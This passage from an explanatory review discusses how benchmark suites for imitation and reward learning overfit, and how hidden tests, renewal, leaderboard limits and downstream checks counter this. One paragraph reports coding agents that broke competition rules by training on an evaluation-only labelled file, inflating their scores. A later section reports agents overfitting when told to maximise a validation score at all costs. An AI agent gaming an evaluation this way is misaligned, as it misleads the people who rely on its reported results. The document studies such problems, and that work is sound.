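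Developers can thus use a benchmark to rank reward models for choosing among answers from a given language model, and to identify very bad reward models for any use. For PPO, a ranking of good reward models means little unless it specifies the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the leading model's training recipe to their own line of models instead of downloading the leader.

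That advice assumes that the mismatch between reward model and policy causes the poor results. Their experiments support this but don't prove it, because every policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Reward models based on Llama Instruct might be worse for PPO with any policy. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would test this. If the mismatch is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should do better.

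## What makes a benchmark suite hard to adapt to

Researchers have mostly looked for adaptation after a suite became popular, when it is hard to tell methods adapted to the suite from methods that merely suit its tasks. A suite's makers can also try to prevent adaptation from the start. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) worked out how to do this for programs that learn by trial and error in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*.

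Whiteson and colleagues model an evaluation as an exchange between a designer, who builds a learning algorithm, and an evaluator, who tests it. The designer cares only about the score, even if the algorithm is useless for anything else. They don't accuse real researchers of this, since most bias is unintentional. But if even such a designer has to build a good algorithm to get a good score, honest researchers no longer need to worry about fooling themselves.

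Benchmark scores are usually useful only as evidence of how well an algorithm will do on the target distribution. In Mountain Car, a standard test task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and a policy for this has no practical use. A good score that doesn't carry over to the target distribution is evaluation overfitting. In the extreme case, a designer could write the best Mountain Car policy into a program, which would then outscore every algorithm that has to learn one.

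An algorithm can specialise without overfitting. Whiteson and colleagues call it fitting when an algorithm specialises in the target distribution at the expense of tasks outside it, and they consider this desirable. For example, an algorithm for robot arms may fail on walking robots without harming its users, but it is overfitted if it works only on the three arms in the benchmark suite.

Whether results show overfitting depends on what the benchmark is supposed to represent. CQL did well on D4RL's datasets for walking robots and badly on Minari's datasets for the same robots. CQL may simply be fitted to recordings of mixed quality, if that is what D4RL was supposed to represent, but its results look more like overfitting if D4RL was supposed to represent recorded robot behaviour in general.

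### Open, secret and meta-generalised evaluation

The remedy that Whiteson and colleagues propose is to draw the test tasks at random from a distribution instead of reusing one task. Their example is a competition in which a program hovers a helicopter as close as possible to a fixed point. The wind differs from trial to trial, and the program has to adapt to it during the flight. They describe three ways to run such a test:

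| Method | What the designer knows | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | How likely each wind is, with unlimited practice | Tailoring the program to one wind | Designers can still exploit a wrong guess about real weather |
| Secret | Only a fixed set of practice winds | Tailoring to one wind or to a wrong guess | A neutral third party has to keep the secret |
| Meta-generalised | A range of possible climates, each with its own winds | The same as the secret method | The number of trials may be prohibitive |

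In the meta-generalised method, the evaluator first draws a climate and then a series of winds from it, so the program has to cope with the evaluator's uncertainty about the weather. The secret method needs far fewer trials, and it also works when evaluators can collect examples from a distribution but can't write it down. But Whiteson and colleagues thought it practical only for competitions, where everyone enters at about the same time. To compare new methods with old ones, someone would have to keep the secret for years.

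Whiteson and colleagues demonstrated the open method with a program that divides the range of each observation into cells and learns a value for each cell. One version adjusted the range as it learned, another used a single range wide enough for every task, and a third was given the right range in advance. For each of three families of tasks, they tuned each version on 25 randomly altered tasks and tested it on 100 new ones. The adaptive version beat the fixed one in all three families and roughly matched the one that was given the right range. On a single task, a designer could have found the right range by trial and error, so the ability to adapt would have had no value. The experiment shows that if a suite is meant to favour methods that can handle a certain kind of variation, its tasks have to vary in that way. It doesn't show that the adaptive version is a good method in general, because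 the tasks were chosen to favour it.

Creating a new task by randomly sampling a new wind takes almost no effort. In imitation learning, each new task also needs new demonstrations, which take hours if people provide them.

### Eight criteria for a suite

The argument by Whiteson and colleagues, together with the evidence on how rankings change, suggests eight criteria:

| Criterion | Problem it addresses | Tried in imitation or reward learning? |
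|---|---|---|
| A stated target distribution | Nobody can tell fitting from overfitting | Partly, in suites such as MAGICAL that list what the tests vary |
| Fresh or secret test tasks | Methods tailored to known tasks | In a few competitions |
| Scheduled renewal | Gradual adaptation, and scores bunched at the top | New versions appear, but on no schedule |
| Many tasks from several expert sources, with the ranking's sensitivity published | A winner that depends on which tasks the suite includes | Yes, by Omi and colleagues |
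| Equal tuning and simple baselines | A winner that merely had more tuning | Yes |
| Tasks that isolate causes | A ranking that nobody can explain | Yes, in DERAIL |
| Limited feedback to entrants | Overfitting through repeated testing | In one reward modelling experiment |
| A check against downstream performance | A benchmark that measures the wrong thing | Yes, for robots and reward models |

Stating a target distribution of tasks takes the least effort of these, though it forces the makers of a suite to claim less. The argument for it is that an evaluator can't draw tasks at random from a distribution that nobody has described. None of the experiments tested whether stating a target changes the ranking.

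### Fresh tasks and fresh copies

Optimization researchers have long used generators to make new tests easily. BBOB has 24 functions, and its generator can shift or otherwise transform each one to produce many versions, called instances. This stops an optimizer from relying on the location of one minimum, the shortcut that Kůdela's test exposed.

New instances are a much weaker test of anything that learns from the functions themselves. Petelin and Cenikj (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, trained programs to predict how five optimizers would rank on a BBOB problem. They used 15 instances of each function and put some in the training set and others in the test set. The programs differed in what they knew about each problem:

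| Information about the problem | Pairs of optimizers in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| None, with a random guess | about 50% |
| None, with each optimizer's average rank as the guess | about 30% |
| Crude statistics of the function's values | about 13% |
| 85 standard features of the function's shape | about 10% |
| Only which of the 24 functions it was | about 5% |

The best program used no information about the problem's properties, only a record of which optimizers had done well on other copies of the same function. When Petelin and Cenikj held out whole functions, every program except the random one did about equally well, so the 85 features no longer gave any clear advantage. They add that 24 dissimilar functions may be too few to learn from, so this result doesn't prove that the features are useless.

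A suite for imitation learning should hold out whole tasks, and preferably whole families of tasks, though this leaves fewer tasks for training and tuning. Omi and colleagues tested their algorithm recommender this way by leaving out every dataset from one expert source at a time.

### Who keeps the test secret

The MineRL competitions have already used hidden tests for imitation learning. Entrants submitted algorithms, rather than finished policies, that learn from human demonstrations how to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The organisers then trained each algorithm from scratch on a hidden version of the game with its own demonstrations. The 2020 competition also disguised the observations and actions, which made it harder to build knowledge of Minecraft into an algorithm. However, the hidden version differed from the practice versions in features such as textures, so the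 task itself was much the same.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue for wider use of competitions. Their main concern is leakage, which lets a program use information about the test that it shouldn't have. They recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. Competitions limit the damage because all entrants face the new test at the same time, and the organisers can also run the submitted code on a machine without network access.

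Test data are safest when they are created after the competition closes. In one contest that Sculley and colleagues describe, entrants predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, in several languages, and the organisers collected the test conversations after the deadline. Reward models also predict preferences, so the contest already applied this criterion to reward learning. In another contest, entrants predicted the functions of proteins that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers waited months for the answers.

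Secrecy can still fail through small mistakes. For a competition on detecting alien radio signals, the organisers added artificial signals to real recordings. They had produced the signals with lower numerical precision than the background, and this tiny difference was enough to identify them.

Sculley and colleagues all worked at Kaggle, which runs such competitions. Their paper argues from examples and doesn't measure whether competitions rank methods more reliably than published suites. They accept that outsiders can't reproduce results on a hidden test, which is a serious drawback, but they would give up reproducibility to avoid leaks if researchers had to choose. Competitions also rank complete entries, so a team may win through longer tuning, better data or more computing power, and its rank is then weak evidence about the method it used.

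An entry can gain an unfair advantage even when the test data is hidden. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated attempts at one machine learning task by coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code. In some runs, the agent broke the rules by training on a labelled file intended only for evaluation. Those agents never saw the hidden data, but their models scored between 0.786 and 0.829 on it, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.770. The extra examples came from the same year as the hidden ones, so training on them produced better models, but the improvement had nothing to do with the method. Organisers can prevent this by retraining every entry on the same data, as MineRL's organisers did.

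### Renewal and comparisons over time

Some fields replace their test problems regularly. MIPLIB is a library of optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has had six editions, the latest in 2017, and new editions have replaced problems that had become too easy. The SAT competitions, which compare programs that solve satisfiability problems, have required entrants since 2017 to contribute new problems. The organisers choose from everyone's contributions, which limits the advantage an entrant could gain by contributing problems that suit its own program.

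Benchmark renewal has been less orderly in imitation learning. Omi and colleagues note that Minari has partly replaced D4RL because nobody actively maintains D4RL's original code any more. Another group proposed a successor, D5RL, because existing methods left little room for improvement on the original tasks. New versions can also introduce errors, since papers have copied scores from one version of an environment into comparisons on another.

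Renewing a benchmark suite most clearly helps by separating methods whose scores have bunched together, as harder versions of LIBERO's tasks did. Renewal may also undo adaptation, but this is only an inference from how adaptation builds up, because neither MIPLIB nor the SAT competitions were designed to measure it.

The main drawback of replacing a suite's tasks is that old and new scores are no longer comparable. Running the old methods on the new tasks solves this. That takes fairly little compute for a program that solves equations, but much more for one that trains policies. Omi and colleagues' policies took an average of about six GPU hours each. At that rate, tuning one old method with 25 trials on each of 57 new datasets would take almost 9,000 GPU hours. Replacing only a fifth of the tasks each year could reduce the compute needed, since most of each ranking would still rest on tasks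 shared with the year before. But methods could then keep adapting to the tasks that remained.

### Why varied suites give less stable rankings

A suite with many kinds of task represents a broad target distribution better, but its overall ranking may be less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured this in benchmarks for language and image models. For $m$ models and $n$ tasks, they defined diversity as

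$$D = 1 - \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R_i - \bar R)^2}{n^2(m^3-m)},$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks on all the tasks and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums. $D$ is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order. If the rankings are unrelated, it averages $1 - 1/n$.

They then looked for changes that shouldn't affect the ranking but did. Suppose a benchmark replaces a share of one task's correct answers with random ones. If a share $\alpha_j$ of task $j$ stays intact, model $i$'s expected score changes from $s_{ij}$ to

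$$\alpha_j s_{ij} + (1-\alpha_j)p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the score on the randomised part. All models get the same $p_j$, so the task still puts them in the same order. But the gaps between them shrink, and the task counts for less in the average. Adding noise is therefore a way of changing the weights of the tasks.

Such a change can also determine which imitation learning algorithm ranks first. In the 2022 results from the *imitation* library, GAIL has a higher average than DAgger because DAgger failed on Hopper. If Hopper's weight were less than about 45% of each other robot's, DAgger would have the higher average.

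Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of weights that disturbed each ranking the most:

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% |

Across the benchmarks studied, diversity and this measure of instability correlated at 0.96. The percentages are worst cases, because the search could reduce a task to about a hundredth of its original weight. When every task kept at least half its weight, 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM could still change order, and one model could move through 45% of the list.

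Zhang and Hardt found that OpenLLM's six tasks have a diversity of almost exactly 0.83, the average for six unrelated rankings. But they included only the top 100 of several thousand models. Models with such similar averages tend to differ mainly in which tasks they do well on, so much of the instability may come from near-ties. The four algorithms in the 2022 *imitation* results have a diversity of 0.77 on five robots, compared with an average of 0.80 for unrelated rankings. With so few algorithms and robots, this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect the combined ranking to be stable.

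Zhang and Hardt found a similar problem in benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat others. On more than half of the eleven benchmarks they studied, adding certain weaker models could shift the rank of one of the leaders by at least half the length of the leaders' list.

Making a suite less varied would hide the disagreement without helping anyone whose task is unlike those that remain. It is better to rank algorithms separately for each kind of task and report how often the overall winner changes when the selection of tasks does. This takes very little work once the scores for each task are public. Omi and colleagues have released every trained policy with its score and settings, so users can compute the ranking for the datasets most like their own. Getting enough datasets is harder. Only seven of the team's 114 datasets had human demonstrations, too few for a reliable ranking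 on human data.

### Baselines and diagnostic tasks

Of the eight criteria, equal tuning budgets have the best direct support, since tuning changed rankings in both Omi and colleagues' comparison and the research on tabular data. The rerun of ValueDice showed that organisers also need to tune the simple baselines as carefully as the new methods.

A suite should include baselines that ignore the information it is meant to test, such as Kostrikov and colleagues' constant reward on Hopper. These baselines show how high an algorithm can score without that information, which a comparison with random behaviour alone doesn't show. For robots that follow instructions, the corresponding baseline is the same policy given a meaningless instruction. Both baselines take only a few extra runs.

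Researchers can use small tasks that isolate one cause, like those in DERAIL, to explain why a method ranks where it does. Algorithm designers can exploit these tasks too if they know them in advance, but the tasks are simple enough that new ones are easy to generate. The results are most useful when researchers can see every failure in detail, which conflicts with limiting feedback. A suite's maintainers could resolve this by publishing the diagnostic tasks for practice and hiding the tasks that determine the ranking.

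### How the Ladder limits feedback

Every score an entrant receives reveals a little about the test data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a scoreboard that reveals less. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$ and then does the following for each entry:

1. Calculate its error rate on the hidden test data.
2. Compare this with the best error rate displayed so far.
3. If the new one is lower by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and display it.
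4. Otherwise, display the old one again.

Suppose the step is 0.01 and the best displayed error is 0.24. An entry with an error of 0.233 gets back 0.24, and its designer learns only that it wasn't a clear improvement. An entry with an error of 0.228 gets back 0.23.

The error can fall by a full step only about $1/\eta$ times, which limits how much the entrants can learn. With a step of 0.01 and 1,000 entries, everything the Ladder reveals fits into about 1,900 bits. Exact scores on 4,000 test examples could reveal about 12,000. Blum and Hardt proved that, with $k$ entries and $n$ test examples, the error in the best displayed score grows at most in proportion to

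$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for a scoreboard that displays every score precisely. The worst case is still bad. With 1,000 entries and 4,000 examples, their bound allows an error of more than 20 percentage points even at the best step size.

In practice the Ladder did much better. Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of scoreboard by submitting a vote among random answers that had scored well. The attack inflated the score on the ordinary scoreboard, but the Ladder's score was no further from the truth than the best of that many random guesses would be. They also used the Ladder to recalculate the results of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable entries and little overfitting. Only a few of the top ten changed places, and those differences were too small to be statistically significant, so the Ladder did no visible harm there.

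The version used in these experiments calculates the step from the results. A new entry must improve on the current best by at least $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples and $s$ is the standard deviation, across those examples, of the difference between the two entries. This method suits a small suite poorly, because the test examples are tasks and there are few of them. With the five robots in the 2022 *imitation* results, the step from behavioural cloning to GAIL would be about 0.044, slightly more than GAIL's lead, so the scoreboard would have kept showing behavioural cloning's score.

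The Ladder also assumes that entrants don't pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. A research field is like one entrant with hundreds of accounts, because laboratories read each other's papers. Organisers also can't limit the feedback from a suite that anyone can download and run.

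### When programs do the research

Automated research agents make repeated testing a more pressing problem because they can run a benchmark far more often than a person would. These agents are AI programs that propose a change to a method, test it and use the result to choose the next change.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave agents eight machine learning problems, one of which was to train a reward model on 160,000 human preferences. The agents submitted up to several hundred models per problem and saw each one's validation score. Scores on separate hidden data rose along with the validation scores, with no sign of overfitting. In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best. They did as well as agents that saw the full scores, or slightly better, on all eight problems, though this result comes from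 three runs per problem.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods overfit so little because they are simple to describe, much as Arora and Zhang had argued for image classifiers. They had a new agent, without access to the validation data, rebuild each method from a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The rebuilt method matched the original or came within 5% of it in 38 of 41 cases.

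The agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. Rebuilding the method from a short description failed in all 38, but also in six of the other 64. Organisers could use this rebuilding check to catch entries that have memorised test data.

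It would not detect methods that exploit the structure of a task, such as halving every variable or always giving a positive reward on Hopper. A new agent could rebuild either method from a description a few words long.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, looked at each accepted change instead of only the final result. A small language model spent 200 rounds improving a program that classifies types of forest, with up to eight proposals per round and the same test set throughout. These are the results with 2,000 test examples, totalled or averaged over 30 runs:

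| Rule for accepting a change | Changes accepted | Of these, no real gain | Final gain in accuracy (points) | Exaggeration of the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the proposal with the highest score | about 390 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Keep a population of the best programs | about 430 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Correct equally for every possible comparison | about 40 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE, the new rule | about 95 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

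REUSE reveals to the language model only which proposal it accepted, if any. It also requires stronger evidence as the search goes on, because the number of possible histories grows with every round. With $K$ proposals per round, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories with $p$ accepted changes before round $t$, and REUSE divides its permitted error among them. With a total permitted error of 5%, each comparison in the first round gets 0.16%, while an equal division over the whole run gives each one 0.003%. The larger share in early rounds probably explains why REUSE accepted more real improvements than the equal division did.

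The two studies agree more than they seem to. In both, reusing the test set hardly distorted the final scores, but Sun and colleagues found that up to a fifth of the individual steps were not real improvements. So an agent's final method is probably much better than its first, but a ranking may well put two neighbouring versions in the wrong order.

Neither study tests adaptation to a suite of tasks, because each search reused examples from a single problem. An agent that trained thousands of policies on D4RL could learn what suits D4RL's particular mazes and robots, and testing it on new episodes in those mazes wouldn't reveal this. *AutoSFT* (2026), an agent system that chooses training data for language models, takes a simple precaution by also reporting results on benchmarks that its agents were not trying to improve. A gain limited to the target benchmark would then be visible.

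### Checking a suite against its purpose

A suite can satisfy the other criteria and still rank methods by something that users don't need, so its makers have to compare the ranking with how well the methods work in actual use. Sculley and colleagues describe an encouraging example, a competition to predict how quickly the RNA in vaccines breaks down. Entrants improved on the best previous method by 25% in four weeks, and the organisers then confirmed that the winning solutions also worked on much longer molecules than any in the competition.

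Similar checks exist for robots and reward models, but they take a lot of work. RoboArena's reference ranking of only seven policies took thousands of runs on real robots. The makers of a suite can't do that for every new method, but they could do it for the leading methods, which users will choose between, each time they renew the tasks. To check the ranking of learning algorithms and not just finished policies, they would also have to repeat the training with new demonstrations from the people and robots the suite is supposed to represent.
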